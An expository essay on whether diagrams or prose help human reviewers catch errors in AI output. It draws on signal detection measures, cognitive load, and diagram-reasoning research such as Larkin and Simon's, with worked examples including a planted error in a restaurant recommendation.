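# Diagrams or Text for Human Reviewers of AI: Accuracy and the Split-Attention Effect

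## What a human reviewer of AI does and how accuracy is measured

A human reviewer checks an AI system's output and must accept, reject or correct it. Reviewers mostly read prose, though much of it could be presented as a diagram, with or without text beside it. In the 1980s, Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon explained why a diagram can be easier to use than sentences that carry the same information. Psychological research on teaching materials has also described a split-attention effect, in which people must spend extra mental effort merging sources that are placed apart. Whether these findings help reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes depends on the reviewer's task and how success is measured.

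Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for the best French restaurant in Nashville and requires a modest bill, good food and good service. The assistant recommends Chateau West and explains its choice in seven steps. In step 3, it claims that Chateau West meets the budget requirement. The reviewer also sees a list of four candidates with their price tiers, and seven excerpts from customer reviews, each labeled with the restaurant it describes. Chateau West is in price tier 3 of 4, the other candidates are all in tier 2, and one customer of Chateau West complains of an "$80 substandard meal for two". The recommendation is therefore wrong because of the error in step 3, and the reviewer has all the information needed to find it on the screen. If the assistant had recommended Le Sel, the reviewer should have accepted the answer.

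The item comes from *Beyond Accuracy*, in which Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built 19 like it and gave them to five language models acting as reviewers. They tested no people on these items, so their results are evidence only about language models as reviewers, though the job is the same for a person.

Other reviewers see different material. A radiologist may see an explanation of a single decision. In an example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a tool marks suspect regions on a head scan and gives a probability of bleeding. A language model may supply a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is the step-by-step reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer. (Chen and colleagues wrote the seven steps in the restaurant case from a template, so they are not a reasoning trace, though they resemble one.) When the AI system is an agent, which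 acts as well as answers, the reviewer may have an action record, a log of the agent's steps, its calls to outside tools, the results and any comments. Someone who must judge a whole system, such as a hospital's safety officer, usually reads an audit summary that condenses many cases or tests. Gaube and colleagues describe the work in all these settings as monitoring and intervening. In their scheme, the least demanding task is only to take over when the system fails. Spotting wrong outputs is harder, and spotting them while leaving the good ones alone is hardest.

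Article 14 of the EU AI Act (consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires providers to build high-risk systems with "appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that overseers can interpret the output correctly and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. The article does not prescribe a format for the material shown to overseers. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. How to show compliance is unsettled. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but an experiment is needed to show whether overseers catch errors.

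### Working memory and cognitive load

To find the fault in step 3, a reviewer has to keep four facts in mind at once: the requirement is a modest bill, the assistant chose Chateau West, Chateau West is in tier 3, and the alternatives are in tier 2. People do this with working memory, which briefly holds the few things they are currently thinking about. *Advancing the study of solving linear equations with negative pronumerals* cites two well-known estimates of its capacity, George Miller's of about seven units and Nelson Cowan's of about four, and adds that people soon lose what they do not rehearse. Experienced reviewers can hold more because their knowledge lets them treat five pieces of information as one familiar unit, while a newcomer must hold each piece separately.

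Cognitive load is the amount of working memory a task takes up. Part of it is intrinsic, meaning that it belongs to the task whatever the display looks like. Intrinsic load depends on element interactivity, the number of items a person must hold in mind together because each makes sense only in relation to the others. Checking the spelling of "Chateau West" involves almost no interactivity. Checking the budget step involves four or five interacting items, since "tier 3" means nothing without the requirement and the alternatives. The rest of the load is extraneous. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* attributes it to interacting elements that are there only because of how the information is presented. If the price tiers were on a different screen from the seven steps, having to remember numbers between screens would add extraneous load.

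Intrinsic and extraneous load add up, and a person whose total exceeds capacity starts to lose track. According to *Cognitive load, affect, and regulatory strategies*, expertise reduces intrinsic load and better design reduces extraneous load. The choice between prose and a diagram therefore mainly affects extraneous load. These definitions come from research on teaching, where overload matters because it stops people from learning. A reviewer needs to notice that one of the restaurants costs too much, but doesn't need to remember the restaurants afterward.

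### Hits, false alarms and reliance

To measure how well people notice such things, an experimenter needs items whose correct verdict is already known. In practice, this means planting errors in some outputs and leaving others sound. Two proportions then describe a reviewer's verdicts. The detection rate, H, is the share of flawed items the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items the reviewer rejects.

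Research on AI advice calls these mistakes over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting AI output that is wrong and under-reliance as rejecting output that is right, so the over-reliance rate is 1 − H and the under-reliance rate is F. Some experimenters use a narrower definition. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a procedure in which people decide alone, see the AI's advice, then decide again, and it counts over-reliance only when someone abandons a correct first decision for wrong advice. Someone who was wrong at first and then accepts a wrong answer counts as over-relying only under the broad definition, so rates from the two kinds of study are not directly comparable. The narrow definition also fits review poorly, because reviewers seldom form a verdict before reading a long action record.

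A reviewer can correctly reject a recommendation by luck. Someone who rejects the Chateau West recommendation because the food sounds poor scores a hit without finding the error. Under a stricter measure, reviewers must also name the faulty step, and they score a hit only if they point to step 3. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 98.1 percent of the models' correct rejections named the requirement that the recommendation had violated. This measure matters most for long reasoning traces and action records, where a reviewer who only vaguely senses a problem doesn't know what to correct.

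### Telling flawed from sound, and being suspicious

A reviewer can raise H without becoming more skilled, because anyone who grows more suspicious of everything will catch more errors. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, measures skill separately from suspicion. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to the oversight of AI.

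Imagine that every item leaves the reviewer with some impression of wrongness, and that the reviewer rejects whenever the impression passes a certain threshold. Flawed items give stronger impressions on average, but the impressions vary, so that flawed and sound items form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it for the basic model, in which both curves have the same width. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from H and F:

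d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell flawed from sound. A negative c means that the reviewer tends to reject and a positive c that the reviewer tends to accept, but the sign depends on which answer the experimenter treats as positive. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for instance, a negative c means a tendency to accept the AI system's advice.

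In an invented experiment, reviewers judge 100 flawed and 100 sound restaurant recommendations in one of three displays. With plain text, they reject 70 flawed recommendations and 20 sound ones. With a red warning added to every recommendation, they reject 83 flawed and 34 sound. With no warnings but each restaurant's price printed next to the step that mentions it, they reject 83 flawed and 20 sound. Reporting only the detection rate would make the two new displays look equally good. A calculation that also includes wrongly rejected recommendations distinguishes them, because only the warnings increased those rejections.

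For plain text, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.20) is −0.84, which makes d′ 1.37 and c 0.16. With the warnings, z(0.83) is 0.95 and z(0.34) is −0.41, so d′ stays at 1.37 and c drops to −0.27. The reviewers are no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones than before. They caught 13 more errors but also raised 14 more false alarms. With the prices in place, d′ rises to 1.80.

| Reviewer or display | H | F | d′ | c | Percent correct, 5% flawed | Percent correct, 50% flawed | Percent correct, 80% flawed |
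|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.16 | 79.5 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| Text with warnings | 0.83 | 0.34 | 1.37 | −0.27 | 66.9 | 74.5 | 79.6 |
| Text with adjacent prices | 0.83 | 0.20 | 1.80 | −0.06 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 82.4 |
| Rejects everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | −2.58 | 5.0 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| Accepts everything | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 2.58 | 95.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |

The bottom two rows need a correction before the formulas can be used, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common one, which adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of items. Rejecting all 100 flawed items then counts as 100.5 out of 101. With this correction, d′ is 0 for the reviewer who rejects everything, as it should be, but the exact value of c depends on the number of items in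 the experiment.

Real displays can shift the criterion while leaving sensitivity roughly unchanged. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked without help, some received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI system that was right 70 percent of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. People who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, with c lower by 0.19 to 0.34 than among people working alone. More knowledgeable participants had a higher d′ but were no less prone to the shift. This criterion measures readiness to report a theme, which is not quite the same as readiness to trust the AI system, but comparing accuracy alone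 would not have revealed the shift.

The language models that Chen and colleagues tested shifted in the opposite direction. When the customer reviews carried no restaurant names, adding a detailed trace raised the models' false-alarm rate from 39 to 60 percent and moved c from −0.94 to −1.59. Their accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent, although they were no worse at telling flawed cases from sound ones. Their d′ rose slightly, from 2.42 to 2.66, but that rise deserves little weight. The models missed no errors with the detailed trace, so the correction for extreme rates largely determines the value of d′.

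### What "percent correct" hides

Percent correct is the measure most readers expect, and it depends heavily on how many of the items are flawed. If p is the flawed share, percent correct is p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F). The last three columns of the table apply this formula to the same reviewers with the same H and F, and the ranking changes from column to column. The warnings look harmful when 5 percent of items are flawed, make almost no difference at 50 percent, and look like a clear improvement at 80 percent. A reviewer who rejects everything without reading scores 80 percent in that last column, ahead of people who read the items carefully in either plain text or text with warnings. (The table holds H and F fixed, which is generous. Real reviewers may relax when errors are rare.)

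Experimenters often make at least half of their items flawed, because rare errors would require very long sessions. Errors may be much rarer in deployment, where an inattentive reviewer can therefore still score a high percent correct. With 5 percent of items flawed and a d′ of 1.37, the criterion that yields the most correct verdicts is about 2.2. A reviewer who used it would be right 95.1 percent of the time but would catch 7 of every 100 errors.

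Nobody would want that reviewer, because a missed error usually costs more than a false alarm. The best criterion depends on those costs as well as on the flawed share. In the equal-width model it is

c = ln[ ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ] / d′

If 5 percent of items are flawed, the neutral criterion of 0 is best when a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. With that criterion, the same reviewer would catch about 75 percent of the errors and reject about 25 percent of the sound items. Chen and colleagues make a similar calculation for their software reviewers. Among 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the detailed trace prevents 7 misses but causes 105 more false alarms, so it is worth using only if a miss is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

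## How a diagram saves search and inference

In the invented restaurant experiment, d′ rose when each price stood next to the step that mentioned it, even though every price was already on the screen. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, give a reason to expect real gains of this kind. They wrote out what a reader has to do to solve a problem from sentences and from a diagram, in enough detail for a computer program, and then compared the amount of work. They ran no experiment for the paper.

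### A reader made of rules

Their model separates the information on the paper from the rules in the reader's head. The information is a data structure made of small elements, such as "weight 1 hangs from rope p". Each rule pairs a condition with an action. For example, if a weight of known size hangs from a certain rope and from no other, the reader records that the rope carries that weight. Whenever the elements in view satisfy a rule's condition, the reader carries out the action, which adds a new element to the paper. Because nobody can look at everything at once, the model also needs a mechanism that moves the reader's attention from one element to another.

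The reader therefore has three kinds of work to do. Search means finding the elements that a rule needs. Recognition means matching those elements to the rule's condition. This can fail even when the elements are in plain view, because the rule may apply to "alternate interior angles" while the page lists only lines. Inference means carrying out the rule's action.

In a sentential representation, the elements form a single sequence, and each is adjacent only to the next. In a diagrammatic representation, each element has a position in a plane. Many elements can share a position, and a reader who looks there sees them all together. The definition depends only on arrangement, so a table made entirely of words is diagrammatic in this sense.

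A diagram and a text can be compared fairly only if they carry the same information. Larkin and Simon call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader can infer the same things from each. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. A list of coordinates and a curve plotted from them are informationally equivalent, but a reader can pick out a peak or a sudden jump at a glance only from the curve. Larkin and Simon admit that "quick" and "easy" are imprecise, since both depend on the rules the reader has. *What Constitutes An Effective Representation?* (Cheng, 2016) cites work on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, in which solution times differed up to sixteenfold between versions with the same underlying structure.

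### The pulley problem

The first worked example comes from elementary mechanics. A rope runs over pulley A. Its left side (p) holds up a weight of 1 unit, and its right side (q) helps hold up a second weight. Pulley A hangs from the end of another rope, which goes up (x), over pulley B, down (y), under pulley C and up again to the ceiling (z). Pulley B hangs from the ceiling. A short rope (s) connects pulley C to the second weight below it. The ropes and pulleys weigh nothing, there is no friction and nothing moves. The problem is to find how heavy the second weight is.

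Everyone Larkin and Simon had observed working on this problem drew a sketch. For the comparison, they left the sketch out and translated the wording into a list of 25 elements. Four rules are enough to solve the problem. A rope that holds a weight by itself carries that whole weight. The two sides of a rope running round a pulley carry equal loads. A rope that holds up a pulley, or hangs from one, carries the sum of the loads on the pulley's two sides. A weight held by exactly two ropes equals the sum of their loads.

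The solution takes seven inferences with either the list or the diagram. The table gives the number of elements a reader of the list must look through at each step. It also shows the steps at which a reader of the diagram might try a wrong rule first.

| Step | Inference | Elements searched in the list | Possible false start in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first weight hangs from p alone, so p carries 1 | 25 | No |
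| 2 | p and q run over pulley A, so q carries 1 | 7 | Yes |
| 3 | x holds up pulley A, so x carries 1 + 1 = 2 | 20 | Yes |
| 4 | x and y run over pulley B, so y carries 2 | 19 | No |
| 5 | y and z run under pulley C, so z carries 2 | 14 | Yes |
| 6 | s hangs from pulley C, so s carries 2 + 2 = 4 | 22 | No |
| 7 | The second weight hangs from q and s alone, so it weighs 1 + 4 = 5 | 31 | No |
| Total | 7 inferences | 138 | 3 |

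The counts for the list are based on the assumption that the reader starts at the top and, after each inference, continues from the sentence that supplied the last useful element. The reader also searches newly inferred elements first, starting with the most recent. To apply a rule that requires something to be absent, the reader has to search the entire list, which is why steps 1 and 7 require the most searching. At step 1, the reader checks all 25 elements to make sure that no other rope holds the first weight. At step 7, the same kind of check covers 31 elements, because the list now includes the six loads inferred so far. Those two checks account for 56 of the 138 elements searched.

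In the diagram, every rope that holds a weight touches it, so a reader looking at the weight can see that no other rope holds it. The reader then moves along a rope or pulley to an adjacent location, and never has more than two to choose from. At three of the steps, the reader can try a rule too early. After step 1, for example, the reader might try to work out the load on x before knowing the load on q. The attempt fails immediately because a number is missing, and only the right move remains.

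The diagram also leaves the reader less to remember. A reader of the list has to remember that p carries 1 while looking for the sentence about pulley A, and only the labels show that two sentences concern the same rope. The diagram needs no labels because each rope can be identified by its position.

Both readers apply the same rules the same number of times, so nearly all of the difference in the counts comes from finding what the rules need. The counts don't imply that people will be 46 times as fast with a diagram, because the 138 are glances at elements and the 3 are abandoned attempts. The model also assumes that shifting attention to a neighbouring location takes almost no effort, and that the list reader doesn't remember where anything was a moment earlier.

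### The geometry problem

In the second example, recognition matters more than search. Two lines cross a pair of parallel lines and meet between them at a point x. Point x halves the part of one crossing line that lies between the parallels. The task is to prove that the resulting triangles are congruent, meaning they have the same shape and size. On paper, the figure looks like an hourglass, with the parallel lines as its top and bottom.

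Each triangle has one half of the divided stretch as a side, so those sides are equal. The angles at x are equal because they lie opposite each other where two lines cross. The angles at the far ends of the stretch are equal because they are alternate interior angles, which lie between two parallel lines on opposite sides of a line that cuts both. The triangles are therefore congruent, because two angles and the side between them are equal.

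None of these rules applies to the problem as worded. The text mentions lines, a crossing point and a segment cut in half, but the rules apply to angles, sides and triangles, so a reader who has only the text must first construct those objects. Larkin and Simon wrote a set of "perceptual" rules to do this, such as one that adds a segment between any two points on the same line. They also needed rules to mark the two sides of each line, because without them the program could not distinguish the angles at a crossing.

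They ran the rules on a computer. The program started with 15 elements, and the perceptual rules added 78 more in 41 steps. The geometry rules then added 10 more in five steps to finish the proof. So almost nine-tenths of what the program added was what anyone sees by looking at the hourglass.

Searching the list adds more work. In a simplified version with 48 elements, finding one takes 24 looks on average. A typical rule uses about ten elements, so finding them all takes about 240 looks. In the diagram, the ten elements are at one or two points for three of the four rules, so 24 to 48 looks are enough even if the reader doesn't know where to start.

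The diagram's advantage in this example depends on Larkin and Simon's assumption that the eye delivers all the perceptual elements "at essentially zero cost". They apply this assumption cautiously, to points, angles and triangles, which any educated person notices. The program still has to work out which angles are alternate interior ones, since not everybody would spot them. But the paper does not measure how much effort people spend on reading a figure.

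### What the diagram and its reader must bring

Unlike pulleys and triangles, the steps of an argument and most of the things that AI systems report on have no shape to draw. Larkin and Simon also look at diagrams in which position stands for something else. In a supply and demand graph, height represents price and distance to the right represents quantity. The demand curve slopes down, the supply curve slopes up, and the market settles where they cross. If the government taxes each unit sold by k dollars, the supply curve moves up by k, and the crossing point moves left and rises by less than k. Anyone who can read the graph sees at once that the price buyers pay will rise by less than the tax and that they will buy less. Reaching the same conclusion from sentences takes a page of argument or some algebra.

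A diagram loses this advantage if it separates information the reader needs to use together. For a train of two cars behind an engine, physicists draw each car separately with only the forces that act on it, because those are the forces in that car's equation. Beginners often put the force that car A exerts on car B in the drawing of car A. The page then has all the right arrows, but they aren't grouped as the equations require. Skilled solvers also draw the forward arrow longer than the backward one, so they can check at a glance that the drawing fits a train that is speeding up. This check is the closest example in the paper to a reviewer's work, because it is meant to catch a mistake rather than produce an answer.

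The reader also needs the right rules for drawing conclusions from a diagram. An expert chess player sees an open file, a column of empty squares running from one side of the board toward the other, where a beginner sees only a number of empty squares. Physics professors complain that students refuse to draw diagrams, and Larkin and Simon reply that a diagram is nearly useless to students who have not learned to draw conclusions from one. They compare this to reading a familiar language in an unfamiliar alphabet. Someone who reads Russian fluently in Cyrillic will struggle with the same words in Roman letters, although the information is the same. People who have spent years reading text may therefore do badly at first with a new kind of diagram, and a single short test of it may measure their lack of practice.

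### Free rides

The logician Atsushi Shimojima gave a name to the conclusions that appear on the page without anyone having inferred them. In a thesis of 1996 and a book of 2015 he called them free rides. Blake, Stapleton and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Free Rides and Observational Advantages in Set Visualizations*, illustrate the idea with travellers, and a shortened version of their example needs only three sentences:

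- Everyone who visited Uganda visited Denmark.
- Everyone who visited Denmark visited Germany.
- No one visited both Germany and Mali.

To draw these facts with Euler circles, one puts the circle for visitors to Uganda inside the circle for Denmark, puts that inside the circle for Germany, and draws the Mali circle so that it doesn't overlap the Germany circle. The diagram then also shows that everyone who visited Uganda visited Germany, that no one visited both Denmark and Mali, and that no one visited both Uganda and Mali. For example, the Uganda circle must be inside the Germany circle because the Denmark circle, which contains it, is. Drawing three of the six relationships between pairs of groups therefore shows the reader all six.

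Free rides are possible because a drawing has to give every item a position, but this is sometimes a drawback. Without the sentence about Mali, the person drawing the diagram would still have to put the Mali circle somewhere, and a reader may mistake its position for a fact. Prose can leave the position unstated.

Shimojima's claim is also more modest than the name "free ride" suggests. In the passage Blake and colleagues quote, a free ride spares the reader a deduction, but not the effort of noticing the relevant part of the diagram and interpreting it. Larkin and Simon had treated that effort as about zero, but the experiment by Blake and colleagues suggests that it is high for some diagrams.

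They recruited people online, and 404 completed the study. Each person answered 20 multiple-choice questions, picking which of five statements had to be true given five sentences like those above. One group saw only the sentences. Three other groups each saw the same sentences with one type of diagram: Euler circles, linear diagrams or Venn diagrams. A linear diagram represents each set as a horizontal line, and the lines overlap where sets share members. A Venn diagram always has the same five overlapping ellipses, with the empty regions shaded. For every question, the correct answer was a free ride in all three types of diagram.

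| Material | Correct, all questions | Correct, "everyone who…" | Correct, "no one visited both…" | Mean time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences only | 51.1% | 60.4% | 41.8% | 47.6 s |
| Sentences and Euler circles | 91.0% | 91.8% | 90.3% | 30.2 s |
| Sentences and linear diagram | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.4% | 29.5 s |
| Sentences and Venn diagram | 51.1% | 50.3% | 51.8% | 43.3 s |

Euler circles cut the error rate from 49 to 9 percent and saved about a third of the time, even though readers had more to look at. Venn diagrams offered the same free rides but brought no overall gain. They helped with questions about groups that had no member in common, but on questions about one group inside another, people were less accurate with them than with the sentences alone. These results may still overstate how well Venn diagrams work, because 54 people in the Venn group failed to finish, compared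 with 11 in the Euler group, and those who stayed were probably more able or more patient.

Blake and colleagues suggest, while calling it speculation, that the difference depends on what the eye picks out. A circle inside another circle is visible as a shape. In the Venn diagram, the other four ellipses cut each ellipse into 16 pieces, and the reader has to find the unshaded ones and mentally assemble them before comparing anything. This is recognition in Larkin and Simon's sense, and it takes considerable effort. Participants could have ignored the diagram and relied on the sentences beside it, but the drop in accuracy suggests that many didn't. In a second study, where the diagrams appeared without sentences, the Venn diagrams did better than text.

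In the first study, the answer to every question was visible in the diagram, which is about as favourable to diagrams as a test can be. The Euler result is therefore best read as a measure of how much a diagram helps when it shows exactly the fact the reader needs.

### When the diagram shows the alternatives

Information with an "or" in it is harder to draw. Bauer and Johnson-Laird (1993), in *How Diagrams can Improve Reasoning*, tested whether diagrams can still help people reason about it. In one of their problems, the reader learns that Raphael is in Tacoma or Julia is in Atlanta, or both, and that Julia is in Atlanta or Paul is in Philadelphia, or both. This leaves five possible situations. In four of them Julia is in Atlanta, and in the fifth she isn't, so Raphael must be in Tacoma and Paul in Philadelphia. The strongest conclusion is therefore that Julia is in Atlanta, or else Raphael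 is in Tacoma and Paul in Philadelphia. According to Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, people reason by imagining the situations that the premises allow, and they make mistakes because they cannot keep several in mind at once.

Their first experiment used diagrams in which ovals stood for cities, a square meant "or both", and a crossed circle meant "or, but not both". People drew correct conclusions from 28 percent of the diagrams and 32 percent of the verbal problems, so the diagrams made no difference. The diagrams only restated the sentences in symbols, so a reader still had to remember what the square meant and work out the five situations unaided.

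The second experiment used redesigned diagrams that showed a path with gaps in it. Each gap stood for a city and each loose piece for a person, and a piece fitted only a gap of its own shape. The reader had to find ways of completing the path from one side to the other. The diagram made it easy to see that Julia's piece could either close a gap or stay outside the path. The participants were 48 Princeton undergraduates without training in logic, who solved four problems each. Half saw only diagrams, and half saw only words. Some students worked on problems about switches and lights instead of people and cities, which made no difference. With diagrams, 74 percent of the conclusions were correct, compared with 46 percent with words. The average time, counting both right and wrong answers, was 99 seconds with diagrams and 135 seconds with words.

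The results fit the idea that people struggled to keep track of alternatives. Across both formats, they solved 76 percent of the problems with "but not both" and only 45 percent of those with "or both", which leave more possibilities open.

Bauer and Johnson-Laird present the result as an answer to Larkin and Simon, who had written that inference is "largely independent of representation". But the sentence they quote assumes that readers apply equivalent rules to both formats. Someone who traces a path and imagines dropping a piece into a gap is applying everyday rules about routes and shapes instead of the rules of logic that the verbal problem calls for, so the experiment doesn't contradict the theory. Besides shortening the search for the information that reasoning needs, a well-chosen diagram can replace a hard kind of reasoning with an easy one, which the pulley and geometry examples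 don't show.

### Beyond indexing by location

Peter Cheng, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, empirically tested the mechanics problem from Larkin and Simon's paper. *Why Diagrams Are (Sometimes) Six Times Easier than Words* (Cheng, 2004) reports a sixfold benefit for the diagram over the sentences. The effect is large and in the direction the model predicts, but an overall ratio cannot show how much of the saving comes from search. Cheng thinks that placing related things together explains only part of the advantage, hence the paper's subtitle, "Benefits beyond Locational Indexing".

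Cheng's 2016 paper lists indexing by location as one of 19 criteria for a good representation. Another is that each thing should have a single symbol, so the reader doesn't have to hunt for every place it occurs. Other criteria favour reasoning that takes little effort. In particular, judging by eye is preferable to imagining a change, which is preferable to reasoning in words.

The main example is a head-on collision between two balls, where the problem is to find their final velocities from their masses and initial velocities. The textbook method is to solve two equations together, one for conservation of momentum and one for conservation of energy, which involves a quadratic. In 1669 Christiaan Huygens and Christopher Wren presented a diagram to the Royal Society that solves the problem with a ruler. In Cheng's version, the solver draws an arrow for each initial velocity and a line for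 the two masses end to end, rescales the line to match the arrows, completes a parallelogram, and measures the final velocities off the page. Like the path with gaps, this diagram changes the inference itself, because the rules for drawing it incorporate both conservation laws and the solver never has to manipulate them.

A diagram also makes some mistakes easier to see. Cheng tabulates an impossible case in which balls of 5 and 3 kilograms both start at 2 metres per second in the same direction and end at −1 and 3. Energy is the same before and after. A reader working from the figures can find the fault by multiplying each mass by its velocity and noticing that total momentum drops from 16 to 4, or by realising that two balls moving at the same velocity would never meet. A correct diagram has the same width before and after the impact, because the width is the difference between the two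 velocities. Here the difference is 0 before and 4 after, so the lines cannot form a parallelogram. Cheng argues that a hard-to-read representation may keep people from spotting errors, but supports this by reasoning, not with an experiment in which people looked for errors.

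## When diagrams are read less accurately than text

In the experiment by Blake and colleagues, people who had Venn diagrams beside the sentences answered some questions less accurately than people who had only the sentences. Diagrams can be read less accurately than text for at least four reasons. A diagram may require details that nobody knows. It may suit a different question from the one the reader is trying to answer. The reader may not know the conventions of its layout. A graph may show everything that happened, whereas a writer describing the same events has already picked out what matters.

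### Details that a drawing cannot leave out

The philosopher George Berkeley noted that the word "triangle" covers every kind of triangle, while a drawn triangle has to be equilateral, isosceles or irregular. Stenning and Oberlander (1992), in *Implementing Logics in Diagrams*, call this property specificity. A system of representation is specific to the extent that it forces people to supply certain kinds of information, such as where things are, even if they don't have that information.

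Suppose A, B and C stand in a row, and the only information is that A is to the left of B, C or both. Four of the six possible orders fit this description.

| Order | A left of B | A left of C | B left of C | Fits the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A C B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| B A C | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C A B | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| B C A | No | No | Yes | No |
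| C B A | No | No | No | No |

The four orders have only one thing in common, which is that A is not at the right-hand end. Someone who draws the row has to pick one order. If they pick ABC, the drawing shows A left of B, A left of C and B left of C, none of which follows from the sentence. A reader may take these for facts, as with the Mali circle. The same problem arises when an AI system reports that a fault lies in the database or in the network, because a diagram with a single arrow from the database would present a possibility as a finding.

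Drawing all four rows avoids the problem, but the number of drawings grows quickly. A second sentence of the same kind, about three other people, makes 16 combinations, and a third makes 64. The alternative is a convention, such as a dashed outline for a person who could be anywhere in the row. If A is dashed and a solid B is to the left of a solid C, the drawing covers ABC, BAC and BCA. It wrongly includes BCA and omits ACB and CAB.

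Stenning and Oberlander describe the limitation in general terms. In the strictest kind of system, each diagram fits exactly one situation. Conventions let one diagram fit several situations, but some sets of situations may still have no diagram of their own. Nearly all the diagrams people use have some conventions like this, so they share the limitation.

In *A Cognitive Theory of Graphical and Linguistic Reasoning* (1995), a longer statement of the same theory, Stenning and Oberlander argue that specificity also makes diagrams easy to use, because the reader can look at one definite case and doesn't have to keep several in mind. They expect graphics to hinder the reader substantially when the task needs an abstraction that the diagrams can't express.

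Defenders of diagrams can reply that good conventions help a lot. Stenning and Oberlander themselves show how Euler circles can handle syllogisms, arguments such as "All A are B; some C are not B; therefore some C are not A". In their version, a shaded region definitely has someone in it, and an unshaded region may or may not be empty. The reader draws circle A inside circle B, lets circle C cut across both, and shades the part of C that lies outside B. The shaded region is also outside A, so some C are not A. The method works because every valid syllogism proves that one fully described kind of individual exists, in this case a C that is neither A nor B, and a single region can stand for that kind. The method doesn't extend to information with an "or" in it, because such information doesn't single out one case.

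Even "or" can be drawn, as Bauer and Johnson-Laird's path diagram shows. But its designers had to invent it for a particular kind of problem, and they made it show the alternatives because they knew the alternatives made the problem difficult.

This does not contradict Larkin and Simon's theory, which applies only to representations that are informationally equivalent. A row with B to the left of C is not equivalent to the sentence, because it contains information that the sentence lacks.

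### Displays that do not suit the question

Early experiments that compared graphs with tables gave conflicting results. In 1991, information systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed an explanation called cognitive fit. In her account, people solve a problem by building a mental representation from both the display and the task. If the display and the task require the same kind of thinking, there is "no need to transform the mental representation" (Vessey, quoted in TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory*). If they don't, the reader has to convert one into the other, which takes time and makes mistakes more likely.

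Vessey and Galletta (1991), in *Cognitive Fit*, tested the idea with an account's deposits and withdrawals over a year. According to *Decision making with visualizations*, people saw either a graph or a table of the same amounts and did either a spatial or a textual task. To say how much the account holder withdrew in April, for example, a reader of the table finds a cell and copies the number. A reader of the graph has to find a point and compare its height with the axis, which gives only an approximate answer. But the graph directly shows whether the gap between deposits and withdrawals widened during the year, while a reader of the table must subtract month by month.

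Vessey and Galletta expected that giving managers the displays they wanted would do little to improve the speed or quality of their decisions. Designers of review tools should instead find out what people have to do with the information and choose the display to match.

Programming offers a stricter comparison, because a diagram and a text can express exactly the same program. David Gilmore and Thomas Green had proposed the match-mismatch hypothesis, according to which every notation makes some information easy to find at the expense of other information, and people do best when the question matches the notation. An invented rule for a restaurant assistant can take two forms:

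- Forwards: if the restaurant is in price tier 1 or 2, then recommend it if the reviews are good and otherwise put it on a reserve list. If it is in a higher tier, reject it.
- Backwards: recommend the restaurant if it is in tier 1 or 2 and the reviews are good. Put it on the reserve list if it is in tier 1 or 2 and the reviews are not good. Reject it if it is in a higher tier.

The forwards form makes it easy to work out what happens to a cheap restaurant with bad reviews, because the reader follows the conditions down to an action. To find out why a restaurant is on the reserve list, however, the reader would have to start from "reserve list" and work back through each condition above it. The backwards form makes this second kind of question easy to answer, and it is the kind a reviewer asks when they want to know what justified a verdict.

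Green and Petre (1992), in *When Visual Programs are Harder to Read than Textual Programs*, used these two forms to compare text with LabView, a language in which programmers draw diagrams resembling circuits. People read the graphical programs more slowly than the textual ones. If only the match between notation and question mattered, each format should have been faster on some questions. According to Arab's (2017) slides about the paper, the readers included electronics designers who knew circuit diagrams well, and Green and Petre blamed the structure of the graphics, which was harder to scan than the text. A likely reason is that someone reading text can work down the page, while someone reading a wiring diagram has to decide at every junction which line to follow and remember where the others were. The result is about reading time, and slower readers do not necessarily miss more errors,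 but a reviewer with a fixed amount of time would get through less of the program.

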